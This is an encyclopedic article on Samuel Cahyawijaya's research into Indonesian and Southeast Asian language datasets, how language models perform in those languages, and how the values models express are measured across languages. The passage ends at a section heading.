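# Samuel Cahyawijaya on multilingual and cultural alignment of language models

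## Cahyawijaya's career and the datasets for Indonesian and Southeast Asian languages

Samuel Cahyawijaya is an Indonesian computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers process human language. Most of his research concerns widely spoken languages that few computer scientists study, especially those of Indonesia and its neighbours. He has helped to build collections of text, speech and images for these languages, tested how well AI systems handle them, and developed a way to compare the values that such systems express in different languages. He did nearly all of this work with others, sometimes with dozens of co-authors. His longest solo work is his doctoral thesis.

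### Career

According to his website, Cahyawijaya earned a computer science degree from the Bandung Institute of Technology in 2014 and started two organisations in Indonesia, including a non-profit that runs a crowdsourcing platform for healthcare. He then worked as a data scientist and research engineer at Indonesian companies. From 2019 to 2021 he did a research master's at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) on efficient models and languages with little data. He and colleagues also started IndoNLP, a research community for the languages of Indonesia, active since 2020. IndoNLP produced several of the datasets below.

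He stayed at HKUST for his doctorate, which he completed in August 2024 with Pascale Fung as supervisor and Daniel Palomar as co-supervisor. His thesis, *LLM for Everyone* (Cahyawijaya, 2024), examines whether multilingual models serve all languages equally well, whether they represent diverse cultural values, and how to add a neglected language to a model without damaging what it can already do. The thesis builds on joint papers, and its description of Indonesia's languages repeats much of a survey he wrote with eleven others.

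By March 2025 Cahyawijaya was at Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models for businesses. That month, *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2025) presented SEA-VL, a large image collection for Southeast Asia. The same year he and sixteen co-authors wrote *Command-A-Translate* (Kocmi, Arkhangorodsky and colleagues, 2025), which describes a translation system that Cohere built from its general model Command A.

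### Language models and two senses of "alignment"

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Cahyawijaya writes the training objective as the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this average, which means giving a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A language with few texts in the training data supplies few of the terms in the average, so improving the model's command of that language lowers the average very little.

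After this stage, a model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning trains it further on tasks phrased as requests. The model learns to produce an output Y from I(X), which is the input X wrapped in an instruction, instead of from X alone. For translation, X might be an English greeting, and I(X) a request to translate it into Indonesian. After training on enough tasks in enough different phrasings, the model starts to follow instructions for tasks it was not trained on.

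Preference training usually comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, developers fit a "reward model" to those rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Kocmi and colleagues used DPO for Command A Translate. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles.

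This last group of methods belongs to what Cahyawijaya calls value alignment, which means training a model so that its answers match human instructions, preferences and principles. He notes a weakness of RLHF, which is that the preferences are implicit in the rankings, so nobody has to write down what they are. RLHF also doesn't require anyone to record whose preferences they are.

The other sense of "alignment" in his work is older and more technical. Cross-lingual alignment began in statistical machine translation around 1990 as the task of matching the words in a sentence to those in its translation. Later models represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space with many dimensions, and researchers noticed that the spaces for different languages have similar shapes. Given n pairs of translated words with vectors xᵢ and yᵢ, one can look for a matrix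 W that minimizes the sum of the distances ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖. A good W maps the vector for Indonesian *kucing* to a point near the vector for English *cat*. When the two spaces match in all their distances, the problem has an exact solution, but the match tends to be worse between distant languages. Today's multilingual models show a good deal of this correspondence without being explicitly trained for it, even when they learned mostly from separate texts in each language. In current usage, a model is cross-lingually aligned when it represents sentences with the same meaning in the same way, whatever their language.

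The two kinds of alignment can conflict. A model that treats a Javanese question exactly like its English translation will tend to give the same answer to both, which is desirable for arithmetic but much less clearly so for a question about duties to one's parents.

### Large languages with little data

A language is underrepresented when it has little data and research relative to its number of speakers, so even a widely spoken language can be underrepresented. *One Country, 700+ Languages* (Aji, Winata and colleagues, 2022), a survey on which the thesis draws, lists 84 million speakers for Javanese and 34 million for Sundanese, the main language of western Java. By common estimates, German has somewhat over 90 million native speakers and Swedish about 10 million, so Javanese has nearly as many speakers as German, and Sundanese has more than three times as many as Swedish.

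Javanese and Sundanese have far less online text than their numbers of speakers would suggest. Aji and colleagues found more than 3 gigabytes of Italian articles on Wikipedia but less than 50 megabytes of Javanese ones, although they count the two languages as having similar numbers of speakers. Sundanese had less than 25 megabytes, while languages with similar numbers of speakers had more than 1.5 gigabytes. In CC-100, a large multilingual web corpus, Javanese and Sundanese each made up at most a few thousandths of one per cent of the text. Most of Indonesia's other 700 or so languages have no Wikipedia, and news sites, the obvious alternative source, publish mainly in Indonesian.

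Many of those languages have few speakers. The survey cites a count of 440 endangered languages in the country, and it warns that parents increasingly speak Indonesian to their children because they believe it will help them at school and at work. A remedy that suits Javanese, such as searching the web more thoroughly for text, may therefore be useless for a language with a few thousand speakers who rarely write it.

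Even for Javanese, more text would not solve everything, because the language varies by region and level of politeness. When Aji and colleagues asked native speakers to translate basic words, those from western and central Java gave *ora* for "not", while those from the east gave *gak*. Both words belong to *ngoko*, the everyday style. In *krama*, the polite style used with elders and people of higher standing, the word is *mboten*. A system that recognizes and uses only *ora* will misread a complaint from Surabaya, in the east, and may sound rude to an older person.

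To test whether such differences affect software, the group had speakers put 29 simple sentences into three regional kinds of *ngoko* and into *krama*, then ran three programs that identify a text's language. Google's CLD3 recognised 83% of the central *ngoko* sentences as Javanese but only 55% of the eastern ones, while FastText recognised 38% and 10%. The exact figures mean little with 29 sentences per variety (CLD3's gap is eight sentences), but all three programs did better on central than on eastern *ngoko*. This is probably because they were trained on Javanese Wikipedia, whose contributors write in the central dialect or in *krama*. Researchers use these programs to find Javanese text on the web, so text that the programs fail to recognise is left out of new datasets.

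Speakers also mix languages, sometimes within one word. *Ngetag*, "to tag" someone in a photo, joins a prefix from Betawi, the local language of Jakarta, to an English verb. Spelling varies too, because people mostly speak these languages and seldom learn to write them. In eastern Javanese, "there is" can be spelled *ana*, *ono* or *onok*. Aji and colleagues recommend that datasets state the dialect and level of politeness of their texts. Users would then at least know what kind of Javanese a model was tested on.

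### From IndoNLU to SEACrowd

The group's earliest resources covered only Indonesian, the national language. *IndoNLU* (Wilie, Vincentio and colleagues, 2020) contains twelve tasks that test whether a system understands Indonesian, from recognising the emotion in a tweet to finding the answer to a question in a news passage. Cahyawijaya was one of four equal first authors. Most of the datasets already existed but had no official split into training and test material, so research teams could not compare their results. The group set these splits. It also gathered Indo4B, a corpus of roughly four billion words, and used it to train IndoBERT, a set of BERT-type models, which analyse text but do not write it.

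The sequel, *IndoNLG* (Cahyawijaya, Winata and colleagues, 2021), covered six text-generation tasks, including summarisation, chat and translation, and added Javanese and Sundanese. The group trained two models, IndoBART and IndoGPT, each with under 140 million parameters. Javanese and Sundanese together made up about 1% of the words in the training corpus, which the group raised to about 3% by sampling them more often. They found no suitable parallel text for translating between Indonesian and Sundanese, so they used the Bible for both local languages, which gave just under 8,000 verses each. This was a practical choice, but scripture is very different from everyday speech in either language.

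NusaX, a joint project led by Genta Indra Winata, uses more everyday language. It consists of social media posts and online reviews that human translators put into ten local languages, with labels for positive or negative sentiment. Because the sentences are the same in every language, researchers can compare a system's performance in Buginese and Balinese without worrying that one set of sentences was harder.

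Many older datasets were kept on private drives or in undocumented formats. In *NusaCrowd*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2022) invited the owners and other volunteers to register these datasets in a common catalogue. It lists 137 datasets, of which 118 have standard loading scripts and 14 became public for the first time. The catalogue does not store the data, and owners keep control of their material. The datasets include text, speech and images in Indonesian and 18 other languages, two of which (Tok Pisin and Tetun Dili) are from neighbouring countries, but about three quarters of the datasets are Indonesian text. In 2024, Holy Lovenia led SEACrowd, which took the same approach to all of Southeast Asia, a region with more than 1,300 languages. Cahyawijaya lists SEACrowd among his affiliations.

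### Cultural relevance in text

Cahyawijaya's group uses the term "cultural relevance" for how much a text or image reflects the life of the people it should represent. A sentence in faultless Javanese can still lack it if the content has nothing to do with Java. Cultural relevance cannot be measured directly, and the group's two main studies of it use quite different proxies.

*NusaWrites* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of obtaining text: scraping Wikipedia, paying native speakers to translate, and paying native speakers to write. The translators produced 72,444 sentences in 11 languages from Indonesian tweets and hotel reviews. The writers were asked for paragraphs of at least 100 words on set topics such as food, religion, sport or sadness, and produced 57,409 in ten languages. Ambon, Bima, Makassarese, Musi and Rejang previously had no public corpus. The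 comparison used Javanese, Sundanese, Madurese, Minangkabau and Buginese, but Buginese had no translations because the group found only one willing and qualified translator.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues counted English loan words to judge relevance. They reasoned that people use local languages for daily conversation, so a corpus full of scientific terms and foreign names probably doesn't reflect that use. Loan words made up about 0.1% of the tokens in the written paragraphs and about 1% in the translations, but 5% to 15% in the Minangkabau, Sundanese and Buginese Wikipedias. The paragraphs and translations also contained more everyday local words, such as *indomie* (a brand of instant noodles) and *angkot* (a shared minibus).

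The gap is large, but part of it comes from the task's design. The writers had instructions to use only the local language except for names, and topics that steered them towards daily life, whereas an encyclopedia has a different purpose. The count also leaves out borrowings from Indonesian, which the group considered impractical to separate out, although Indonesian is the language displacing the local ones. Nobody asked speakers to read the three kinds of text and say which sounded like their own lives.

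The evidence on vocabulary is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. For Javanese and Sundanese, all three methods gave almost equally varied text, with translation slightly ahead, while Wikipedia was slightly ahead for Minangkabau. Buginese stands out because its Wikipedia consists largely of short articles built from the same template. The group also trained small language models on each corpus and checked how well they predicted the sentences in NusaX. Models trained on the paragraphs or the translations did much better than those trained on Wikipedia. But NusaX is a set of translated posts and reviews, so this test favours the translations, as Cahyawijaya and colleagues acknowledge. The study establishes fairly firmly that scraping fails for some very poorly documented languages. Its case for original writing over translation is weaker and rests mainly on the loan words.

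### Cultural relevance in images

SEA-VL addressed a similar question for images, on a far larger scale and with more than ninety authors. This time, people judged relevance directly. Cahyawijaya and colleagues compared photographs from volunteers, images filtered from existing web collections, and AI-generated images.

The volunteers sent in their own photographs with captions in English and their native language. At least two validators rated each picture on a five-point scale. The highest rating was for things unique to the region, such as pad thai or the Petronas Towers. The middle rating was for things that came from elsewhere but are common there, such as Chinese dishes popular in Singapore, and an average at this level was enough for a picture to be accepted. In 85 days the project received about 10,000 pictures and accepted 8,018. Contributors earned points towards co-authorship,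 with twice as many for a picture from Laos or Timor-Leste as for one from Indonesia. Even so, 3,242 of the accepted pictures are from Indonesia and 12 are from Timor-Leste.

For the web images, software turned each picture into a vector, calculated its average similarity to a reference set of Southeast Asian pictures from two earlier datasets, and kept pictures above a threshold. To set the threshold, Cahyawijaya and colleagues had three to five people judge samples of 50 images from each band of scores, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether each image was relevant to Southeast Asia. About 85% of the sampled images in the two highest bands were relevant. The team then ran the filter over some 1.3 billion images from two web collections, LAION and COYO. It kept 1.72 million, and removing near-duplicates left about 1.27 million. The whole process took four days. The web images and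 the volunteers' photographs together make up the reported total of 1.28 million, although one passage in the paper gives only about 495,000 crawled images, which is inconsistent with that total.

The 85% may not hold for the final dataset, because it is an average over samples from three collections, and only one of these, COYO, was also a source for that dataset. COYO's samples scored 82% and 78%. Nobody rated images from LAION, the larger source. The paper's comparison with other datasets gives the relevant share of SEA-VL as 80%. That would be about a million relevant pictures among the 1.28 million, still far more than any earlier collection had.

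It is also hard to say how much better the volunteers' pictures are. The paper reports at least 89% relevance for them, but that figure comes from the five-point scale, while the 85% comes from the yes-or-no question. Validators did not have to come from the country in the picture and were told to consult Google or Wikipedia when in doubt. The filter is also biased, because it selects pictures that resemble the reference pictures, and neither reference set covers Myanmar, Brunei or Timor-Leste. It will tend to exclude pictures of a Burmese festival, for example, if they look like nothing in the reference set.

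Cahyawijaya and colleagues asked four image generators for pictures of people eating named dishes, visiting heritage sites or taking part in traditions. On a scale from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (correct), no model reached an average of 1.5 in any category, while real photographs scored close to 3. The team left the generated pictures out of the dataset and advises against using such images where cultural accuracy matters. Only one person rated each category, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. A bigger limitation is that the newest of the four generators came out in early 2025, so the result may not hold for later ones.

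The study also did not train a model on the collected images, which is the step that would matter most to users. It therefore remains unknown whether a model would learn more about Southeast Asia from a million mostly relevant pictures than from 8,000 carefully checked ones. The study recommends using crawled images for training and volunteers' photographs for difficult tests. This advice is sensible, but it is based on cost and quality ratings, not on any measured effect on a model.

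### Other work

Cahyawijaya also co-wrote two 2023 papers on code-switching, the mixing of languages within a conversation, and *IndoRobusta* (2022) examines how well models cope with mixtures of Indonesian and other languages. *LinguAlchemy* uses linguists' knowledge of the structure and geography of languages to help models handle languages they have not seen. *Greenformers* (2021), which he wrote alone, reduces the computation and memory needed by transformers, the networks behind today's language models. NOPE tests whether models that read images report objects that are not there. He has also worked on recognising emotion in speech and on models for clinical notes, and was one of several hundred contributors to BLOOM, an open multilingual LLM. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (2025), Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, including Cahyawijaya, found that filters meant to catch harmful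 requests often react to particular keywords rather than to what the user intends.

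## How well language models handle these languages, and how they can be adapted

Shared tests let researchers measure how well language models understand and write the languages of Indonesia. In an early study from 2023, Yejin Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested ChatGPT on reasoning, factual reliability and a range of languages, and found it weaker in languages with less data. Cahyawijaya's thesis covers Indonesia more fully, comparing six LLMs on Indonesian and 17 local languages, ranging in size from Javanese to Rejang, which has about 350,000 speakers.

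### The 2024 evaluation

Four of the models were open and had 7 to 13 billion parameters: BLOOMZ, LLaMA-3, mT0 and Aya-101. The other two were larger commercial models, GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI and Command-R from Cohere. In the understanding tasks, a model had to name the sentiment, emotion or topic of a text, given an instruction in English and no solved examples.

The thesis reports the results as macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels. For a label such as "angry", precision P is the share of the texts the model called angry that are angry, and recall R is the share of the angry texts that the model found. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high. If half the texts are positive and half negative, a program that calls everything positive has an accuracy of 50% but a macro F1 of 33%.

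In the local languages, the open models scored about 40%. Classical methods such as logistic regression, which learn from labelled examples which words predict each label, scored about 67%. Only the commercial models did better, with GPT-3.5 Turbo at 70.87% and Command-R at 75.56%. In Indonesian, Command-R scored 91.76%.

The comparison with classical methods is uneven, because those methods had labelled training examples in each language and the LLMs had none. It therefore gives little evidence about which system had learned more Javanese, but it does show that in 2024 a team with some labelled sentences would have got better results from a decades-old method than from an open LLM. The commercial models may have been trained on the test sentences, which would inflate their scores, but this can't be checked because the companies did not disclose their training data.

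The models' performance depended heavily on how closely a language was related to Indonesian. They did about as well in five languages close to Indonesian, such as Minangkabau and Banjarese, as in Javanese and Sundanese, which often appear in multilingual training data. They did much worse in the other ten. Models can apparently handle a small language better if it is related to a large one, even when developers have collected no text in the small one.

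The LLMs were far worse at writing these languages than at understanding them. In translation between Indonesian and the local languages, all six scored well below both older statistical systems and small models trained for the task. Native speakers of Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau graded samples of the output from A to D. In Sundanese, only about 20% of the sentences from the two best models got an A or B. In Minangkabau, roughly 70% of the sentences from the best two got a D, as did every sentence from BLOOMZ and mT0. But for Indonesian, the graders preferred the commercial models' sentences to the human reference translations.

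### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models have beaten many of these scores. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) tested models on the NusaX sentences and the translated part of NusaWrites. On NusaX, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached a macro F1 of 78.6% without any solved examples, compared with 75.2% for a classical method trained on each language. Jev, a cheap commercial model that only classifies, scored 78.2%. Five of six Claude and GPT models were 4 to 14 points more accurate than Jev across the tests.

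An LLM given no examples can now beat the classical methods, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Fadli and colleagues tested the Claude and GPT models on only 100 or 200 sentences per language, and these models may have trained on NusaX, which has been public for years. Labelled data remains useful. In the tests on the complete datasets, which excluded the Claude and GPT models, small models trained on 3,400 translated sentences per language still led by 4.6 points on sentiment and 1.8 on emotion.

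A language's similarity to Indonesian still affects accuracy too, at least for Jev. When Fadli and colleagues replaced local-language sentences with human translations into Indonesian, Jev's accuracy rose by up to 37.2 points, with the largest gains in the languages least like Indonesian.

The best recent evidence on harder tasks comes from *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests in 12 Southeast Asian languages. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 99.2% of school mathematics problems in English and averaged 96.4% in the eight languages with less data. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 93.2% to 36.2%. Only two of those eight languages, Javanese and Sundanese, are local languages of Indonesia, so Gemini could be weaker in them than its average suggests. The difference is probably not large, because the slightly older Gemini 3 Flash scored above 92% in mathematics in every language.

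Writing has improved as well. In translation from English, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna had error scores of 3.5 for the languages with less data, close to their 2.4 for the others. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.6. Software calculated these scores, however, and a native speaker might still find the translations stiff or impolite.

Recent evidence is scarcer for the smaller languages. For *LoraxBench*, Aji and Cohn (2025) had professional translators put six Indonesian tasks into 19 local languages, then tested models up to Gemini 2.5. The models did clearly worse in most of these languages than in Indonesian, and translation was especially hard for Toba Batak, Buginese, Gorontalo and Makassarese. All models handled everyday Javanese better than polite *krama*. Number of speakers was a poor guide to performance, as models did well in Musi and Banjarese, which have far fewer speakers than Sundanese.

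A developer's list of supported languages is also an unreliable guide. In an example from *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), GPT-5.4 did not list Balinese when asked which languages it supports, but it correctly translated a Balinese sentence about a child's first day at school.

### Knowing a language and knowing its culture

*COPAL-ID* (2023) tests local knowledge, such as what people following a Jakarta custom would do next, which a model may lack even if it understands every word of a sentence about the custom. Five writers who grew up in Indonesia and know Jakarta well wrote short situations, each with two possible causes or consequences, one more plausible than the other. Every item depends on a local custom, a locally familiar name or thing, or a feature of the language such as a figure of speech.

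Command-R scored highest in the thesis evaluation, at 72.81%, where guessing gives 50%. Aji and Cohn report that people reach about 95%. In their own tests, most models scored near chance and only a handful did well. Scores fell further when the same questions were in local languages.

Because the questions were the same, that further fall must come mainly from the language. It doesn't measure how well the models know Balinese or Buginese customs. The original questions lean heavily towards Jakarta, and Aji and Cohn removed the most Jakarta-specific ones before translation, so the remaining questions mostly test knowledge that Indonesians share. A translated test can measure whether a model can use what it knows in Buginese, but questions about Buginese life have to be written by someone who knows it.

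The thesis also used MABL, in which a model chooses between two interpretations of a figure of speech. In Javanese and Sundanese, the LLMs scored between 52% and 58%, and chance is again 50%. XLM-R, an older and much smaller model trained on English examples of the task, reached about 60%. Cahyawijaya concludes that LLMs have very limited cultural understanding in these languages.

The low scores do not necessarily reflect a lack of cultural knowledge, since a model that cannot follow a Javanese sentence will also fail to interpret its imagery. In another experiment in the thesis, Cahyawijaya gave Aya-101 some similar sentences with their translations, and its accuracy rose by about 8 points in Javanese and 4 in Sundanese. The translations helped with vocabulary but could have taught the model little about Javanese life, so a good part of the original failure was probably linguistic.

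*Thank You, Stingray* (2024), a project led by Cahyawijaya, tests models on "false friends", words that look the same in two languages but differ in meaning. *Selamat pagi* means "good morning" in Indonesian, but a Tagalog reader could take it as "thank you, stingray". Annotators for both languages prepared each set of sentences. According to the paper's full title, models of the time could "not (yet)" tell such meanings apart. These errors may be a side effect of cross-lingual alignment, since a model that represents related languages similarly may also merge words it should keep separate.

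*WorldCuisines* (Winata, Hudi and colleagues, 2024), which had Cahyawijaya among its many contributors, contains questions in many languages about pictures of dishes from around the world. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) makes guessing harder than it is in COPAL-ID or MABL, because a model must first work out from clues which Indonesian province a question is about, and then choose among three answers about its customs.

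### InstructAlign: adding languages through parallel sentences

Adding Javanese to an existing model is difficult because there is little text to train on, and further training tends to damage the model's existing abilities, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2023) tried to solve both problems at once in *InstructAlign*.

They started with about 2,000 sentences that exist in English, Indonesian and seven local languages, and turned pairs of them into instructions. Take Indonesian *Saya makan nasi* and Javanese *Aku mangan sega*, both "I eat rice". The method can use such a pair in three ways:

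- **Bilingual denoising:** the model sees the Indonesian sentence and a Javanese one with a gap, *Aku … sega*, and must restore the full Javanese sentence.
- **Translation:** the model sees only the Indonesian sentence and must produce the Javanese one.
- **Similarity:** the model sees two sentences and must judge whether they mean the same. The matching pair calls for a yes, and a pair with some other Javanese sentence calls for a no.

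To prevent forgetting, the group used experience replay, mixing in 100,000 examples from the model's earlier instruction tuning so that every training step used equal parts old and new material. This worked well in the smaller of their two models, BLOOMZ with 560 million parameters. Its average score in English and Indonesian fell from 61.21 to 54.05 after similarity training without replay, but rose to 63.79 with replay.

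The main results are for the 1.1-billion-parameter version. The tests used tasks for which the model had seen no examples in the local languages. Scores are weighted F1, in which frequent labels count for more.

| Test | Before | Denoising in one language, with replay | Similarity, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local languages: sentiment, NusaTranslation | 64.01 | 71.46 | 71.89 |
| Local languages: sentiment, NusaX | 41.50 | 45.73 | 49.23 |
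| Local languages: emotion | 2.80 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| Local languages: topic | 5.35 | 5.49 | 5.81 |
| **Local languages: average** | **28.42** | **31.38** | **32.50** |
| English: sentiment, NusaX | 57.41 | 61.30 | 63.78 |
| Indonesian: sentiment, NusaX | 58.58 | 60.83 | 59.34 |
| Indonesian: sentiment, second dataset | 80.40 | 73.25 | 75.74 |
| **English and Indonesian: average** | **65.46** | **65.13** | **66.29** |

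The average score for the new languages rose from 28.42 to 32.50, but the gains were uneven. Sentiment scores rose by almost 8 points on both datasets, while the model remained useless at identifying emotions and topics. The average for the old languages is also misleading. It rose slightly because English improved by more than 6 points, but one Indonesian score fell from 80.40 to 75.74, so the model lost some of its earlier ability in Indonesian.

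Aligning the languages may also have caused less of the improvement than Cahyawijaya and colleagues suggest. Their comparison method, which filled gaps in sentences of a single language without a translation, still reached 31.38. Alignment therefore added about one point on average, nearly all of it on NusaX. English improved too, so extra practice on old tasks may account for part of the gain, but the study had no control trained only on the replayed examples to test this.

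The alignment objectives mattered more in the tests without replay, where denoising with a translation and judging similarity both helped the smaller model in the local languages, while plain translation made it worse. Cahyawijaya suggests this is because a sentence pair yields only one translation exercise but many exercises in filling gaps or spotting mismatched pairs. Languages outside the training set also benefited, though less than those in it. Buginese and Toba Batak lagged behind, probably because they share fewer words with the others. The group had no budget to try the method on models above 1.1 billion parameters, so its value for today's much larger models is unknown.

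### Help within the prompt

With in-context learning, the user puts solved examples into the prompt, and the model picks up the task from them without any change to its parameters. In the cross-lingual version, the examples are in a well-supported language, usually English, and the question is in another. *LLMs Are Few-Shot In-Context Low-Resource Language Learners* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and Fung, 2024) studied this approach in 25 languages with little data, six of them from Indonesia, using two open models with about 7 billion parameters each.

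Their new method, query alignment, relies on LLMs being able to use a dictionary in the prompt. The thesis illustrates this with an invented language, Qampuqi. The prompt defines *hamham* as "eat", *goba* as "I", *ugyyy* as "you", *be* as "belonging to" and *balabala* as "ice cream", and the models have to translate *ugyyy hamham balabala be goba*. All seven models in the example got the meaning, "You eat my ice cream", including one with only 3.8 billion parameters, though several phrased it more clumsily as "you eat ice cream belonging to me".

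Query alignment does the same with whole sentences. To classify a Javanese hotel review, for example, software searches a collection of parallel text for the Javanese sentences most similar to the review and adds them to the prompt with their English translations. The model then assigns the review a label in English.

This improved the score in 56.25% of the comparisons, by about 10 points of F1, and lowered it in the other 43.75%, by about 5, for an average gain of roughly 3 points. An earlier method, label alignment, translates only the answer labels, such as "positive" and "negative". It improved the score in 11.54% of comparisons and lowered it by about 20 points in the rest. Cahyawijaya and colleagues argue that knowing the Javanese word for "negative" doesn't help a model understand a Javanese review, and that switching the language of the labels halfway through the prompt confuses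 it.

Translating the text into English and adding solved English examples produced larger gains than query alignment or any other method, provided that the translation was good. Where no translation system exists, the group recommends solved examples, either in the language itself or in English. English examples worked about as well if software chose them for their similarity to the question. Query alignment is the fallback for languages with neither a good translation system nor labelled data, and it added little when the prompt already contained solved examples.

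Going through a larger language still helps models newer than those in that study. Han and colleagues found that models of 2026 reason better when told to do so in English than in the language of the question, especially when that language has little data. This is a practical solution for users, but it means that the model depends on English even when the conversation is in Sundanese.

### Cendol and other regional models

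InstructAlign was an experiment on small models. In 2024 Cahyawijaya led a more ambitious project, Cendol, a family of open models for Indonesian and 18 local languages. The team took mT5 and LLaMA-2 models and trained them further on instructions built largely from existing Indonesian datasets. It reported an improvement of about 20% across a range of tasks, but found that the models still lacked knowledge of local culture, which suggests that training on sentiment analysis or translation does little to teach it.

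Later comparisons have been less favourable. In Aji and Cohn's tests, the Cendol model with 7 billion parameters did poorly for its size at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Regional models in general had no clear lead over multilingual ones, although Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian model built on Google's Gemma, had a slight edge. In 2026, SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian model with 27 billion parameters, solved 83.8% of Han and colleagues' mathematics problems in the languages with less data. Gemma 3, a general model of the same size, solved 83.6%, and Gemini solved 96.4%.

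Open models still have one advantage in that others can adapt them. *Lius* (2026) built a translator for Kupang Malay, a language of western Timor, from three Cendol models with at most 1.2 billion parameters. It also borrowed the replay technique, mixing 1,000 examples from Cendol's original training data into the new data.

### Controlling the output language

Sometimes a model understands a request but answers in the wrong language, or changes language partway through. In *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this while the model is running. Cahyawijaya was one of four equal contributors to the paper.

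The method uses the cross-lingual alignment that LLMs develop in ordinary training. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a vector for every token. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, sentences with the same meaning in different languages had an average similarity of 0.92 in the middle layer, compared with 0.59 in the first and 0.38 in the last. The middle layer mostly represents meaning, but it keeps enough information for a simple program to identify the language.

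To isolate that information, the group fed the model sentences in many languages and looked for the 100 directions in the middle layer that best separate one language from another. Averaging the positions of a language's sentences along these directions gives a vector for that language. To switch an answer from English to Indonesian, for example, the software adds α(v₂ − v₁) to each middle-layer vector, where v₁ and v₂ are the English and Indonesian vectors and α controls the size of the change. The later layers then produce Indonesian words.

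The instruction-tuned version's score rose from 63.0 to 81.5 on a test of whether the model keeps to the requested language. The content of its answers was much less impressive. In one example, an Indonesian request for an email to a lawyer about a traffic ticket produced English text about a "tug of war" between two candidates.

Native speakers rated 30 answers per language from 1 to 5. When the method made the model answer English prompts in Indonesian, naturalness averaged 2.77 and correctness 2.00. These scores are poor, but better than the 1.83 and 1.70 the same model received with Indonesian prompts. Thai output scored barely above 1 on every measure, lower than the model's ordinary Thai answers. Lopo and colleagues attribute the low quality partly to the model's small size. They did not try to produce text in Javanese or any other local language of Indonesia, where a model may lack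 the vocabulary that the method is supposed to bring out.

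## Measuring the values a model expresses in different languages

A model's advice can change when a conversation switches to another language. *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Universal Value Representation (UniVaR), a method for measuring such differences across many models and languages. Five of the eight authors, including Cahyawijaya, contributed equally, and a chapter of his thesis covers the same experiments.

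### From surveys to embeddings

Researchers often study a model's values by giving it a questionnaire written for people. Cahyawijaya and colleagues consider this too coarse because it measures few dimensions. Geert Hofstede's theory of national cultures has six, one of which runs from individualism to collectivism. By the group's count, Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values has 19, and the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, has ten. Two models could have identical scores on all of these and still disagree on specific questions, such as whether to laugh at a friend's bad joke.

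UniVaR instead uses an embedding, a vector that represents a whole text. Ordinary sentence embeddings place texts with similar meanings close together, while UniVaR is meant to place answers close together when they express similar values, even if they are about different things. But its dimensions have no names. A survey can show that a respondent cares about tradition, whereas with UniVaR someone has to read the answers to find out why they are close together.

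The theory assumes that a model's behaviour depends on hidden factors of two kinds: V, its values, and everything else, such as wording and reasoning ability. Nobody can observe V directly, so the aim is to find an embedding Z of the model's answers that maximizes

I(V; Z) − H(Z).

Here I(V; Z), the mutual information, is how much Z reveals about V, and H(Z), the entropy, is the total amount of information in Z. Subtracting the entropy penalizes Z for carrying anything besides values. The formula is incomplete if taken literally, because it equals −H(Z | V), which is at most zero, and an embedding that is identical for every answer already reaches that maximum. It works better as a statement of the goal, and the training uses a different formula.

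To bring out V, the group needed "value-eliciting" questions, which Cahyawijaya defines as questions that models with different values answer differently. Asking whether to work overtime or delegate a task would qualify, but asking for a sum would not. This definition is loose, because two models will word almost any long answer differently, even an explanation of a sum. Different answers alone therefore don't show that a question involves values.

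### Training on a million answers

The group started with 87 values from established theories and surveys. GPT-4 wrote 50 scenarios for each value, and another model, Mixtral, turned them into questions. The group removed irrelevant questions by hand, leaving 4,296. Mixtral then paraphrased each one four times, bringing the total to 21,480.

The group used translation software to put the English questions into 24 other languages, and 15 models answered in whichever languages they supported. The group treats each of the 127 combinations of model and language, such as ChatGPT in Chinese, as having its own values. It then used the software to translate the answers back into English, so that UniVaR couldn't tell the combinations apart simply by recognising the language. The group trained UniVaR on about a million question-answer pairs from eight of the models and kept the other seven models for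 testing.

In training, a network takes two random samples of answers from the same combination and turns them into embeddings. It learns to make these two embeddings similar to each other and different from those of other combinations. For sample i in a batch, the loss is

−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)],

where sᵢᵢ is the similarity between the two matching embeddings, sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the first of them and the second embedding of pair j, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. Lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two embeddings. An embedding that never changed would do badly here, since it could not separate one combination from another. Samples of up to five answers worked best.

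The thesis compares the samples to photographs of one face from different angles, which software can match by learning the features they share. Two samples from ChatGPT in Chinese share whatever values the model expresses, but they also share its common phrases, its way of laying out advice and the traces of machine translation from Chinese. Software trained to match the samples may learn these features instead of the values. Cahyawijaya and colleagues recognise this problem, and translating everything into English removes only the most obvious clue, the language itself.

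### Recognising the source of an answer

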